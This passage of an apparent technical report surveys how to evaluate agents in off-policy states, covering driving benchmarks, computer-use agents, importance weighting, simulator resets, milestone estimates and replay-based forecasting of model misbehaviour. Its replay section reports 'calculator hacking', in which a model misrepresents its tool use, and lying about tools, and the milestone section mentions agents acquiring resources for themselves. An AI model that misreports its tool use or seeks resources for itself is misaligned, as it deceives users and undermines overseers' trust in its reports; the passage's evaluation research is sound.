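This is a large improvement on the distance measure. Of the 28 pairs of systems, 25 rank in the same order on both benchmarks.

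Two of the three reversed pairs involve SafeDrive, which came third in NAVSIM and fifth in Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive caution, since Bench2Drive penalizes slow driving. But they also say that the scores they used come from a version of Bench2Drive that reports slow driving separately and doesn't deduct it from the main score. SafeDrive also made more progress in NAVSIM than either of the two systems that overtook it, and it beat both on collisions, road keeping and safety margin. No sensible reweighting of those four measures could have predicted the reversal, so its cause probably lies in something NAVSIM doesn't measure, or in differences between the published experiments.

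The progress measure alone had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the closed-loop score, and the collision measure alone only 0.45. All eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on the collision measure, which leaves little variation for predicting the closed-loop score. The low correlation therefore doesn't mean that avoiding collisions matters little for driving.

Eight systems are also too few for fine distinctions. A standard approximation puts the 95% interval at roughly 0.55 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.90, and roughly −0.4 to 0.9 for the correlation of 0.45. Even these intervals are valid only if the systems are a random sample, which they are not. The systems differ in cameras, network size and training data, and most closed-loop scores come from single runs, although the same system can vary by about 5 points between runs. Wang and colleagues found that a formula with only collisions,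 road keeping and progress gave the same correlation of 0.90, as did the sum of road keeping and progress. With so small a sample, these matching correlations are weak evidence about which measures matter.

Recorded test cases may be more dependable for comparing two versions of one agent than for comparing agents from different developers. Wang and colleagues cite work at Waymo, the self-driving car company, in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures followed a regular curve as a single design grew in size and training data. The relationship did not hold across different designs.

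### Questions about recorded scenes

*DriveHierarchy* (2026) compares open-loop and closed-loop tests that are less closely related. In the open-loop test, 15 vision-language models answer 14,000 questions about recorded traffic scenes, such as how far away a vehicle is or what a pedestrian will do next. They don't propose driving actions. In the closed-loop test, the same models drive in 100 simulated scenarios, and their score is the product of progress, safety and efficiency.

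The rank correlation with closed-loop scores was 0.66 for questions about a single image, 0.60 for questions that require combining several views or moments, and 0.42 for questions about what happens next. The 95% intervals, approximated as before, run from about 0.2 to 0.9 for the highest correlation and from about −0.1 to 0.8 for the lowest. This sample isn't enough to establish that one kind of question predicts driving better than another.

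The models also drove very badly. The best averaged 12.6, although it reached 43.9 on one group of scenarios, and nine of the 15 averaged less than 1.3. Much of the closed-loop ranking therefore compares models that could hardly drive. ReasonDrive, a model specialised for driving, came twelfth on the questions and fourth at driving.

A training experiment gives better evidence that the two abilities are connected. The researchers fine-tuned one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on the kinds of question it had answered worst, without training it on the driving scenarios. Its driving score rose from 0.9 to 8.0. Training only on predicting what happens next raised it to 4.6, and training on distances and locating objects raised it to 4.9. The prediction questions therefore helped improve the model even though they had the weakest correlation. Even the best of these scores is low, and they measure driving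 skill, not a driver's priorities.

### What a rank correlation can hide

Even if a future study of hundreds of driving systems confirmed a correlation of 0.90, an examiner could not assume that a system with a high open-loop score would behave well in a particular conflict.

Bench2Drive's 220 routes cover 44 types of situation, an average of five routes each. A system that scored zero on all five routes of one type would lose at most 5/220 of the total, or 2.3 points out of 100. That is less than the variation between two runs of the same system, so the failure might not change its rank. If all eight systems failed in the same situation, their ranks wouldn't change, however serious the failure.

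The correlation is also the wrong measure for a test of goals. It shows whether systems that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on the other, but the examiner wants to know which of two options a particular system takes in a particular state. On levels where the coin lies at the exit, a mix of coin-seeking and exit-seeking agents of varying skill could produce a correlation close to 1, and the examiner still couldn't tell which agents seek coins.

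### When online scores are higher

Computer-use agents, which click and type as a person would, can score much higher in closed-loop tests than in open-loop ones. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) mentions an agent whose success rate rose from 12% to 36% when its developers tested it online. The agent is SeeAct, and the original paper, *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024), reports somewhat different figures.

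SeeAct uses GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, to choose actions on web pages. Its developers tested several agents on 90 tasks from Mind2Web, a set of recordings of people carrying out more than 2,000 tasks on 137 websites. They scored the agents in three ways. The strict offline score counts a task only if the agent picks the recorded action at every step. A looser offline score allows one mistake. For the online score, the agent works on the live website, and a person judges whether it has completed the task.

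| Agent | Offline, no mistakes | Offline, one mistake allowed | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL, fine-tuned on Mind2Web | 4.4% | 24.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4, text only | 1.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| SeeAct | 3.3% | 12.2% | 37.8% |
| SeeAct, with a person locating the intended button | 13.3% | 27.8% | 51.1% |

The survey's 12% matches SeeAct's lenient score. The survey's 36% is close to the 37.8% in this table and may come from another version of the paper. The rise is much larger on the strict measure, from 3 of 90 tasks to 34. The developers explain that most tasks can be done in several ways, but the recording contains only one. They also updated the dates in some tasks and replaced tasks that no longer worked on the live sites, which could account for part of the rise.

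Sager and colleagues call offline task success a lower bound on the true success rate. This makes sense for the strict score, which requires the agent to match the recording at every step. If such an agent always picks the same action in the same state, it will repeat the recorded run and succeed on an unchanged website. The results for all four agents are consistent with this. The argument fails when the score allows a mistake, because the test then shows the next recorded page as though the agent had clicked correctly. FLAN-T5-XL scored 24.4% offline with one mistake allowed but 8.9% online, where a wrong click affected what the agent saw next.

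The lenient score also put the agents in the wrong order. GPT-4 and SeeAct tied at 12.2% offline, yet SeeAct completed nearly three times as many tasks online. FLAN-T5-XL scored twice as high as either offline but came last online. Its fine-tuning on human recordings probably helped it guess what a person would click next, without teaching it what to do after a wrong click.

This helps explain why recorded tests can overstate performance in driving but understate it for computer-use agents. The traditional driving tests average over separate moments and put the system back on course each time, so they can hide the consequences of a mistake. A strict offline test of a computer-use agent fails the whole task at the first departure from the recording, even if the agent would have finished by another route.

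### Recovery in phone apps

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UItron*, also found that agents completed a larger share of tasks online than offline, in this case in popular Chinese phone apps. Their offline test had 109 tasks and 545 recorded steps, an average of five per task. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an agent from another developer, matched 77.4% of the steps and completed 29.3% of the tasks offline, close to the 27.8% expected if each task had five independent steps ($0.774^5$). Online, it completed 38.9%. Their own agent, UItron, completed 40.5% offline and 44.4% online in its smaller version, and 47.4% offline and 54.1% online in its larger one.

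*UItron* attributes the higher online scores to the agent's ability to recover, for example by going back after a wrong tap, while any wrong step in the offline test fails the task. This is plausible, but the two tests also differed in other ways. The online test used only 86 of the tasks, because the other 23 had login problems or other failures. If UI-TARS had failed all 23 offline, its offline score on the remaining 86 would have been about 37%, which would account for most of the rise. The online test also used versions of UItron with additional reinforcement learning, so UItron's offline and online scores are for different agents.

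The scoring also changed, from requiring an exact match offline to having GPT-4o judge from the whole run whether the agent had finished online. Such judges make mistakes. *ElderBench* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a similar phone benchmark, checked an automated judge against people on one agent's 130 runs, and the two disagreed on about 7%, which is roughly the size of the larger UItron model's improvement.

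A cleaner experiment would give one unchanged agent the same tasks in both settings and have the same people judge all the results. It would also count how often the agent made a mistake and repaired it, to separate recovery from taking a valid alternative route. The distinction matters for a test of goals because returning to the original aim after a wrong tap is evidence about that aim, and an agent that follows a valid route throughout has no setback to recover from.

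### Merging several recordings

A *task graph* allows for alternative routes without giving up the fixed recording. For the 119 offline tasks in ElderBench, Zhan and colleagues built one in four steps:

1. Several people carry out the same task on real phones, while software records each screen, its layout and the action taken.
2. The software compares the text, layout and app on each screen to find the ones that different recordings share.
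3. Each group of matching screens becomes one point in a graph, and each recorded action becomes an arrow from one point to the next.
4. A tested agent moves along the arrows by choosing recorded actions. It passes if it reaches the final point and announces that it has finished.

A tap can land up to 50 pixels from the recorded one, and typed text doesn't have to match exactly. Merging also creates routes that nobody recorded from start to finish. If two people take different routes but pass through the same three screens along the way, the task has four stretches with two versions each, which an agent can combine in $2^4 = 16$ ways.

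The graph still contains only actions that somebody took. An agent that finds a new shortcut fails. So does one that taps the wrong button and goes back, unless one of the people made and corrected the same mistake. The highest score on ElderBench was 31.1% for offline tasks and 76.2% for online tasks, which suggests that this limitation matters. But Zhan and colleagues warn that the two sets contain different tasks in different apps, so the gap may partly reflect a difference in difficulty.

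Merging can also go wrong when two screens look alike but differ in something the agent remembers. In the version of the two-door level with a clock, the room looks the same with ten steps left as with three, but the agent has time to reach the coin only with ten. A graph that merged the two would contain routes that the real level doesn't allow. The same can happen in a shopping app if a previous step changed the basket and the current screen doesn't show it.

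A test of conflicting goals needs a graph with routes to both outcomes. If all the recordings end at the coin, an agent that turns towards the second exit fails, and its result looks the same as that of an agent tapping at random. Adding recordings that end at the exit would let the examiner see which goal the agent reached. Examiners can also add routes from live runs, once people have checked them, so that the graph covers more of what agents do.

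### Reweighting a log

*Importance weighting* is a statistical method for estimating closed-loop behaviour from a log, without running the agent in the environment. It gives a recorded run more weight if the tested agent would have been more likely to produce that run than the policy that actually produced it.

Write $b$ for the policy that produced the log and π for the tested agent. The probability of a run is the probability of its starting state, times the probability of each action, times the probability of each change of state that follows. The starting state and the environment are the same for both policies, so those factors cancel when one divides the agent's probability by the logging policy's. What remains is a product of action-probability ratios:

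$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{b(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

To estimate how often the agent would get the coin, the examiner gives each of the $n$ recorded runs a value $G$ of 1 if it ended with the coin and 0 otherwise, and calculates

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i G_i.$$

In the original two-door level, suppose the logging policy picked each door half the time and went each way half the time in the room, so a quarter of its runs ended with the coin. The tested agent takes the unmarked door with probability 0.1 and then goes for the coin with probability 0.7, so each of those runs has a weight of (0.1/0.5) × (0.7/0.5) = 0.28. The estimate is 0.25 × 0.28 = 0.07, which is how often this agent gets the coin when it plays the level itself.

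The method works well here because the run has only two decisions. Now take a run of 10 steps with two actions at each step, where the logging policy chose at random and the tested agent always picks one particular action in each state. A recorded run has a positive weight only if it matches the agent's choice all ten times. The probability of that is

$$\left(\frac12\right)^{10}=\frac{1}{1{,}024}.$$

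Each matching run gets a weight of 1,024 and every other run gets zero. With 1,000 recorded runs, there is a 38% chance that none match, and the estimate is then zero whatever the agent would have done. To get about 100 matching runs, an examiner needs to record 102,400. At 20 steps, only about one run in a million matches.

Logs from a more similar policy are far more useful. If the logging policy picks the same action as the agent 90% of the time, about 35% of 10-step runs match, each with a weight of 2.9. The method therefore suits a new version of an existing agent better than an unfamiliar agent.

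The examiner also has to know the logging policy's probabilities. Software can save them as it runs, but recordings of humans don't include them, so the examiner has to estimate them from the data. Small errors in these estimates multiply over a run. If each ratio in a 10-step run is 10% too high, the weight is about 2.6 times what it should be.

The examiner doesn't always need every ratio. To estimate how often an agent reaches a state at step 3, the examiner multiplies only the ratios for the first two actions, because later actions can't affect whether the agent gets there. To learn what the agent does in a recorded conflict state, the examiner can skip the weights and run the agent on that state directly. For a language model, that means replaying a recorded conversation, which has its own problems. The examiner still needs the weights to estimate how often the agent would reach that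 state by itself, and with which history.

### States missing from the log

Importance weighting requires *coverage*, which means that in every state the agent can reach, the logging policy must have some chance of taking each action the agent might take. Otherwise the agent can produce runs that could never appear in the log.

Suppose the log comes from a person who always follows the exit sign down the corridor, while the tested agent takes the unmarked door 80% of the time and the corridor otherwise. Every recorded run then has a weight of 0.2/1 = 0.2. If the log covered everything the agent does, the weights in a large log would average about 1. An average of 0.2 shows that the log represents only a fifth of the agent's runs. A common variant of the method divides by the sum of the weights to make the estimates steadier. This removes the warning and gives the estimate that the agent takes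 the corridor every time.

A log that meets the coverage condition may not be useful either, because it may by chance lack runs that the logging policy could have produced, as in the 10-step example. States that appear only in those missing runs contribute nothing to the estimate.

No reweighting can fix this. Two agents might behave identically at the junction and in the corridor but go opposite ways in the room. If the log never enters the room, both agents give the same probabilities for every recorded action, so each run has the same weight for both, and any estimate based on those weights is the same. To tell the agents apart, the examiner has to get the room situation from a source other than the log.

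## Resetting agents to chosen states in simulators

If the environment runs in software, the examiner can use a *reset* to start the agent in a chosen state instead of waiting for it to get there. In the two-door level, the examiner places the agent in the middle of the room, lets it act and notes which way it turns. Every run then yields a choice, so the examiner can measure $p$, the agent's overall rate of going for the coin. Natural runs could only narrow $p$ to a range. However, a trained network can behave very strangely in a state it would not have reached by itself.

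### Four ways to place an agent

Witty and colleagues compared practical ways to produce off-policy and unreachable states. They used Amidar, an Atari game resembling Pac-Man. The player moves along a grid of 88 line segments, and the first time it crosses a segment, it fills that segment and earns reward. Touching any of five enemies ends the game. Their version, Intervenidar, lets an examiner set the positions of the player and the enemies and choose which segments are already filled.

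A *human start* starts the agent partway through a game played by a person. Four people played 30 games each, and the researchers took starting states from 75 recordings of more than 1,000 steps, at every hundredth step from 100 to 900. Every agent can be given the same states, and a person has reached each of them in play. But these states differ from the agent's own games in several ways at once. Both the player's position and the pattern of filled segments may be unusual, and either could cause a failure. People may also play for fun or novelty instead of points, and choosing only long games favours the positions that cautious players reach.

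An *agent swap* starts the tested agent from a state in the middle of another trained agent's run, which is cheaper than recruiting people. Witty and colleagues used five networks as donors, and took states only from the other four when testing one of the five. The agent's position and the filled segments still vary together in these states. The donor may also play so much like the tested agent that the state isn't off-policy, and a weak donor's state may already be hopeless.

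*Random actions* can produce new states without a donor. The tested agent plays normally for 100 to 900 steps, the software makes it take $k$ random actions (10 or 20 in these experiments), and then the agent regains control. Because the agent chose all its earlier actions, the new state is usually close to one it would have reached anyway. However, each agent starts from different states, and random moves can cancel out. The game may also end before the $k$ moves are complete. If the examiner drops those runs, the rest will come disproportionately from safe parts of the board.

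In a *direct edit*, the examiner changes the simulator's variables. Witty and colleagues removed one to four enemies, shifted one enemy along its path, added a segment, filled one to four segments, or moved the player's starting position. They made one kind of change at a time, before the game began, so they could trace a drop in score to that change. All these edits produced unreachable states, which suited their purpose because an agent can't have memorised a response to a board it could never have met. Unreachable states are a drawback in a test of goals if the examiner wants to know about situations that could arise.

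### Standing still in Amidar

The agents were deep Q-networks, which predict the future reward from each action and take the action with the highest prediction. Small edits made them play much worse. In one example, filling a single segment cut the reward by a factor of about ten, even though it left the agent closer to finishing the level. Filling segments and moving the start hurt play the most overall. In those games the agent mostly stood still, and the game often ended before it had crossed a single segment. Games that began from human starts, agent swaps or random actions lasted longer, and the network's predictions were closer to the reward it earned.

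Witty and colleagues trained new networks on each kind of edited board to test whether the boards were simply harder. These networks earned 94% of the baseline reward with an added segment, 90% with a moved start, 77% with filled segments and 74% with a shifted enemy. A network can therefore learn to play those boards, and the original agent's paralysis came from its own training. The network trained on boards with enemies removed earned only 14%, which is puzzling because fewer enemies should make the game easier. A low score in that condition is therefore hard to interpret.

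People can provide a similar check. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses modified Atari games that are meant to be simpler than the originals, and people played some of them to check that they were. On Amidar, people averaged about 115 points in the original and 360 in a modified version, though the confidence intervals were wide and overlapped. On Asterix, people's scores rose fifteenfold after a modification, but the scores of random play also rose ninefold, so much of the apparent improvement may come from points being easier for any player to score.

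Witty and colleagues also tried to train more robust agents. Their ordinary agent had begun every game from the same position, so it had seen only a narrow range of boards. An agent that took 50 random actions at the start of every training game beat it in every condition, earning nearly twice the reward from human starts and on all the edited boards. Training for longer slightly reduced performance on unfamiliar states. Agents that train on thousands of generated levels may do better when placed in a chosen state, but an examiner can't assume they will.

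### Telling confusion from preference

An Amidar agent that stands still on an edited board has lost the ability to play, so its behaviour there is almost no evidence of its goal. Loss of ability is harder to spot in the two-door level, because the agent must move at every step and will end up somewhere. Suppose a coin-seeking agent makes sense of the room on only 40% of placements and turns at random on the rest. It goes left to the coin on 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70% of runs. An agent that always makes sense of the room but chooses the coin only 70% of the time gets the same score.

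To tell these agents apart, the examiner needs a matched state without the conflict. This could be the same room with the second exit moved next to the coin on the left and a bare wall on the right, so that both goals call for the same turn. The confused agent still goes left 70% of the time, while the other nearly always does. Write $c$ for the share of runs in which an agent chooses the coin in the conflict room and $m$ for the share in which it turns the right way in the matched room. If the agent is lost equally often in both rooms and turns at random when lost, its rate of choosing the coin when it is not lost is

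$$\frac{c+m-1}{2m-1}.$$

With $c$ = 0.7, this gives 1 for the confused agent ($m$ = 0.7) and 0.7 for the other agent ($m$ = 1). The correction becomes unreliable as $m$ approaches 0.5. At $m$ = 0.6, an error of one percentage point in $c$ becomes an error of five points in the answer. A lost agent might always turn left instead of at random, so the examiner should also run both rooms in mirror image.

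A competence check covers skills that the matched room doesn't test. If the way to the coin involves a jump and the way to the exit doesn't, an agent that can't jump will seem to prefer the exit. To check for this, the examiner can place the agent before the same jump in a level where both goals lie beyond it. If the network predicts its own future reward, errors in those predictions may also be a sign that the agent can't handle a state. In Amidar, the predictions were about right in normal play but always too high in off-policy and unreachable states, and the errors were largest where the rewards were lowest.

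The examiner must also check that the agent can reach both goals from its new position in the time left, since an edit can easily prevent this. In the cheese mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, some edits leave the cheese in place but may cut the mouse off from it. Placing the cheese at random can put it back in the corner, which removes the conflict. A shortest-path search after each edit catches both problems. The examiner should also check whether any policy could reach the edited state from the normal start.

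Finally, the reset has to include the agent's memory. The maze and CoinRun agents that Langosco and colleagues trained have none, because their networks choose each action from the current image. The Amidar agents receive the current image and the three before it. If an examiner moved the player mid-game and kept the old images, the sequence would show the player jumping across the board, which never happens in normal play.

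Resetting an agent takes more care when it has a longer memory. In the earlier example, the agent follows a lit exit sign on 80% of runs and enters the room only when the sign is dark. If the examiner clears the agent's memory and places it in the room, it remembers neither a lit sign nor a dark one, which never happens in a natural run. To find out what the agent would do in the room on the 80% of runs when it never gets there, the examiner can show it the junction with a lit sign, make it take the unmarked door and then return control. This measures $u$, which natural runs could not provide, although the agent still remembers an action it did not choose. The examiner can do the equivalent with a language model by inserting a text history.

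### Decision squares in a maze

The cheese-seeking maze network is unusually easy to bring to the state an examiner wants to test. Mini and colleagues studied a network trained on mazes with the cheese somewhere in the top-right five-by-five block of squares. They ran it in 10,000 random mazes with the cheese anywhere, then discarded those where the cheese was still in that block or where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner never divided, which left 5,239 runs. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares, and a mouse heading for either destination must cross the decision square, where the two routes divide. A competent mouse therefore reaches that square on every run without the examiner having to place it there.

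The mouse got the cheese in 71.4% of these runs. In some of the other 28.6%, it reached neither the cheese nor the corner, so not all of those runs count as choices of the corner. The network takes only an image of the maze as input, so the researchers could examine the choice directly without running the maze. They drew the mouse on each free square in turn and recorded the probabilities of its next move. The result is a map of arrows showing where the network would go from every square, including squares it would never visit.

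This method makes matched comparisons simple. Two mazes had the same straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, and the same straight-line distance to the corner, but the walking route to the cheese was much longer in the second. The network was far less likely to go for the cheese in that maze. Across all runs, straight-line distance to the cheese also helped predict the outcome, even after allowing for walking distance. A mouse choosing the shorter route would have no reason to consider straight-line distance, so the network's attraction to cheese seems to depend partly on how close the cheese looks. Twelve other networks, trained with the cheese in smaller or larger blocks, showed mostly the same pattern, though the researchers tested each on only about 550 mazes.

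Mini and colleagues also changed the network's internal representation of the cheese. They found eleven sets of internal values that seemed to track its location, and replaced them with values recorded in a different maze. In 200 mazes, this changed the most likely move at the decision square 40% of the time when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and 11% of the time when it was in the same place. So these values affect the choice mainly, but not only, through the cheese's location. This method is a useful supplement to moving the cheese itself, because it leaves the picture of the maze unchanged.

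### Handing one agent's run to another

Research on language-model agents has used agent swaps again, with tighter controls than in Amidar. In *Reach or Solve?*, Liu and Qian (2026) compared two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld, a text-based household where an agent might have to cook some beef and put it on a table. One had learned by imitating demonstrations, and the other had further training by reinforcement learning. Each version made 120 runs of up to 48 actions on 30 tasks.

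After every action, the software tried the possible continuations to check whether the agent was exactly two actions from success. At the first such state, the researchers saved the recorded actions, replayed them from the start to recreate the state, and let each version take the last two actions from its own copy. They checked that the observation, available actions and prompt matched the recording. Both versions therefore had the same history, the same remaining budget and a task they could still complete.

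| Version that acted first | Reached a state two actions from success | Imitation version then finished | Reinforcement-learning version then finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 13.3% | 43.8% | 93.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 82.5% | 58.6% | 96.0% |

Over all 115 states, the imitation version finished 56.5% of the time and the reinforcement-learning version 95.7%. Multiplying across a row gives overall success, so the imitation version working alone succeeded in 0.133 × 0.438 = 5.8% of runs. When the reinforcement-learning version finished those runs instead, success rose only to 12.5%, because there were so few runs to finish. When the reinforcement-learning version acted first and the imitation version finished, success was 48.3%. Most of the imitation version's failures came from repeating actions that changed nothing, long before the final two steps.

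The imitation version supplied only 16 of the 115 states, so the results in its row are imprecise. The version that finishes may also inherit text the other version wrote, which can affect a language model's behaviour. The experiment measured skill, but an examiner interested in goals could use the same search to find states exactly two actions from each of two goals. Both goals would be equally close, and an agent that reached neither would clearly lack competence.

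### Estimating long tasks from milestones

With several resets in a row, an examiner can estimate how often an agent would complete a task that it almost never completes in practice. Phuong and colleagues introduced this *milestone method* in 2024 for dangerous tasks such as an agent acquiring resources for itself. The examiner divides the task into milestones $M_1$ to $M_n$, starts the agent many times at each one as though it had just completed the earlier ones, and multiplies the success rates:

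$$P(\text{task}) = P(M_1)\,P(M_2\mid M_1)\cdots P(M_n\mid M_{n-1}).$$

If the last milestone is arrival at a planned conflict, the product is an estimate of the reach rate.

If a task has three milestones with success rates of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, its overall success rate is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10. With 100 runs per milestone, the standard error of that estimate is about 1.9 percentage points, compared with 3 points from 100 runs of the whole task. The advantage is much greater for rare events. Five milestones at 10% each give an overall success rate of 1 in 100,000. An examiner would need about 100,000 complete runs to expect one success, but 100 runs at each milestone would produce about ten successes at each one.

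Multiplying the milestone success rates gives the right overall rate only if the prepared states resemble the ones the agent produces. Suppose the examiner prepares tidy starting states, but the agent's own work leaves misnamed files and half-finished edits that halve its success at the second and third milestones. The true rate is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.025, a quarter of the estimate, and collecting 100 arrivals would take 4,000 runs instead of 1,000.

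*ChainSWE* (2026) measures how an agent's earlier changes to a code repository affect its later bug fixes. Agents fix a series of bugs in one repository. In one mode, the benchmark applies the correct fixes for all earlier bugs before each new one. In another, the agent continues from its own earlier changes but starts a fresh conversation for each bug. A third mode keeps both the changes and the conversation. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents fixed 58.9% of bugs from the corrected states and 36.5% from their own. Of 663 failures on later bugs, 318 were on bugs that the same systems had solved from a corrected state.

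Those averages probably understate the damage. The first bug in each series, 100 of the 304 in total, is the same in both modes. If agents do equally well on those bugs in both modes, the gap on the other 204 must average about 33 points to produce the overall difference. If later bugs are about as hard as first ones, agents fixed only about a quarter of the later bugs when starting from their own states, less than half their rate from clean states. A drop by half, as in the example, is therefore realistic for at least some tasks.

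Peng and colleagues propose reporting the logarithm of the predicted success rate divided by the observed one. In the example, this is ln(0.10/0.025), or about 1.39. They stress that this number measures a mismatch but doesn't explain it. Its value depends on four features of each starting point: the state of the environment, the history the agent can read, what the examiner has told it about the stage, and its remaining budget. Starting the agent in a clean repository with a fresh conversation and an explicit subgoal changes the first three at once.

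The method can also err in the other direction. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested it on ten tasks with two to eight milestones, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They made 100 complete runs of each task and 100 runs per milestone. They started each later milestone from a randomly chosen run in which the agent had passed the previous one, with the same text and the same number of messages left, whereas Phuong and colleagues had used tidy starting states written by a person. This largely removed the problem of untidy states, so the results mainly show the method's other sources of error.

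When a complete run counted as successful only if it passed every milestone in order, the estimates were good, averaging 44% against an actual 46%. Only one task's success rate fell outside its 97.5% interval, because of a single success in 100 runs. When every run with a correct final answer counted, the actual average rose to 58%. The method underestimated success on all ten tasks, and seven of the actual rates fell outside their intervals. In a scavenger hunt through folders of puzzles, the method predicted 39%, but the agent succeeded in 79% of runs.

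The missing successes came from agents that solved the task without passing the chosen milestones in the chosen order. Højmark and colleagues had picked highly sequential tasks, so they expect a larger bias in open-ended work. A planned conflict can have the same problem. If an agent can get to the room through a window, an estimate based only on corridor milestones will understate how often it arrives.

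The two errors can hide each other. If the agent in the example completes the task by the planned route in 2.5% of runs and by other routes in another 7%, its overall rate is 9.5%. The milestone estimate of 10% then looks accurate, but it misrepresents how the agent completed the task and would badly mislead an examiner who cares about what the agent did along the way.

When an agent never passes any milestone, the method can give only an upper limit on its chance of finishing the task. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, re-examine a result of this kind from Phuong and colleagues. Two versions of Google's Gemini 1.0 failed all ten unaided runs at each of four milestones in a task called "Implement paper", and Phuong and colleagues put the chance of completing it in one try below 1 in 2,700. An agent in use may try again, though, and its chance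 of eventually finishing then depends heavily on how much progress it loses after each failure. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the 40 failed runs give 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 185 attempts at individual milestones. If it keeps the milestones it has passed, they support the same claim for only 10 attempts.

Both limits require that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in real use than from the prepared state, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and point out that the milestone tests don't check it. It can fail even when every prepared state looks exactly right. Suppose an agent finds a workable plan in 10% of runs, and passes both of a task's milestones when it has the plan and neither when it doesn't. If it starts fresh at each milestone, it has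 to find the plan again, so it passes each one 10% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives a predicted completion rate of 1%, but the agent actually completes 10% of runs.

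## Giving language models a history they did not produce

An examiner resets a game-playing agent by changing variables in a simulator. A language model's state is mostly the text in its context, so an examiner can change it by writing text. Each time a developer's program requests a reply from a chat model, it resends the conversation, including the model's earlier replies. If somebody has changed one of those replies, the model continues from the changed version, just as it went on counting from a wrong number that an experimenter had inserted. An agent's state also includes files, web pages and other things outside the text, which the examiner has to supply separately.

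The examiner can *replay* a real conversation with an earlier model and let the new model continue it, or *insert* a history written to contain a conflict. Replayed histories are realistic but contain only situations that have already arisen. An inserted history can contain any conflict the examiner can think of, but the tested model may recognise that it didn't write the replies attributed to it.

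### Replaying conversations from an earlier model

OpenAI uses replay to forecast how often a new model will misbehave once people are using it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method in five steps:

1. Researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with an existing model. They keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message and delete everything after it.
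2. The new model writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to real use.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. For each kind of misbehaviour, the researchers settle on a grading prompt, and another model uses it to label the replies. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the researchers apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

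The *prefix* is the part of the conversation that stays fixed. Starting one model partway through another's run is an agent swap, like those Witty and colleagues used in Amidar, except that a real person wrote part of the earlier run.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four GPT-5-series models, after software had removed identifying details. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content and lying about the use of tools. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before release, then improved the simulation after release and registered new forecasts on 20 April 2026. The new forecasts were still blind, because nobody on the team looked at the real outcomes until the next day. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

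### How close the forecasts came

The forecasts in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) were typically quite good, with a median error of 1.5-fold. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, such a forecast might be 15 or 6.7.

Williams and colleagues compared replay with Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test made up of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. They looked at nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases, for 27 cases in total. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

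That gap depends partly on extremist content, which accounts for three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts. Every model scored zero on those prompts, so the test couldn't predict a direction. Without extremism, Replay is right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. Over all 27 cases, including the small changes, Replay is right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16. Replay still looks better, but the 54% figure understates how well Challenging Prompts did on the content where it could give an answer.

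Replay had more trouble beating a simpler forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4's rates would be the same as GPT-5.2's. Replay was closer in 11 of the 20 categories but no better overall. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but nobody knows before a release which categories those will be.

The worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an audit of replayed conversations would have caught it before that model's release. But for GPT-5.4, they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They had predicted a large fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate tripled.

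### Separating old histories from an unrealistic setting

A miss like this could come from errors in the histories or in the setting. The histories come from an older model, whose replies may have led people to ask for different things. The setting may differ from real use, for example because a search tool returns different results. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues took conversations people had with GPT-5.4 after its release and had GPT-5.4 write the last reply again.

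Write $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ for the rate of misbehaviour when GPT-5.4 continues histories from GPT-5.2, $r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ for the rate when it continues its own, and $r(5.4)$ for the rate in real use. Then

$$\frac{r(5.4\to 5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\frac{r(5.4\to 5.2)}{r(5.4\to 5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

The left side is the whole forecast error. The first factor on the right is the *prefix error*, which compares different histories with the same model and setting. The second is the *environment error*, which compares a real setting with a simulated one when GPT-5.4 has its own histories in both. The two errors can cancel, so if the old histories double the rate and the simulated setting halves it, the forecast is exactly right.

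With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The environment must therefore account for a factor of at least 8 in the 21-fold calculator-hacking miss. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between their software for generating replies and the live product's, and they have since corrected it.

This split is useful beyond forecasting because the theorems about compounding errors give only a worst case for the effect of a new state distribution. Here, the change of histories altered the rates of 20 behaviours by at most a factor of 2.5. That figure also includes changes in who was using ChatGPT and what they wanted, so the model's own replies probably had a smaller effect, unless the two effects offset each other.

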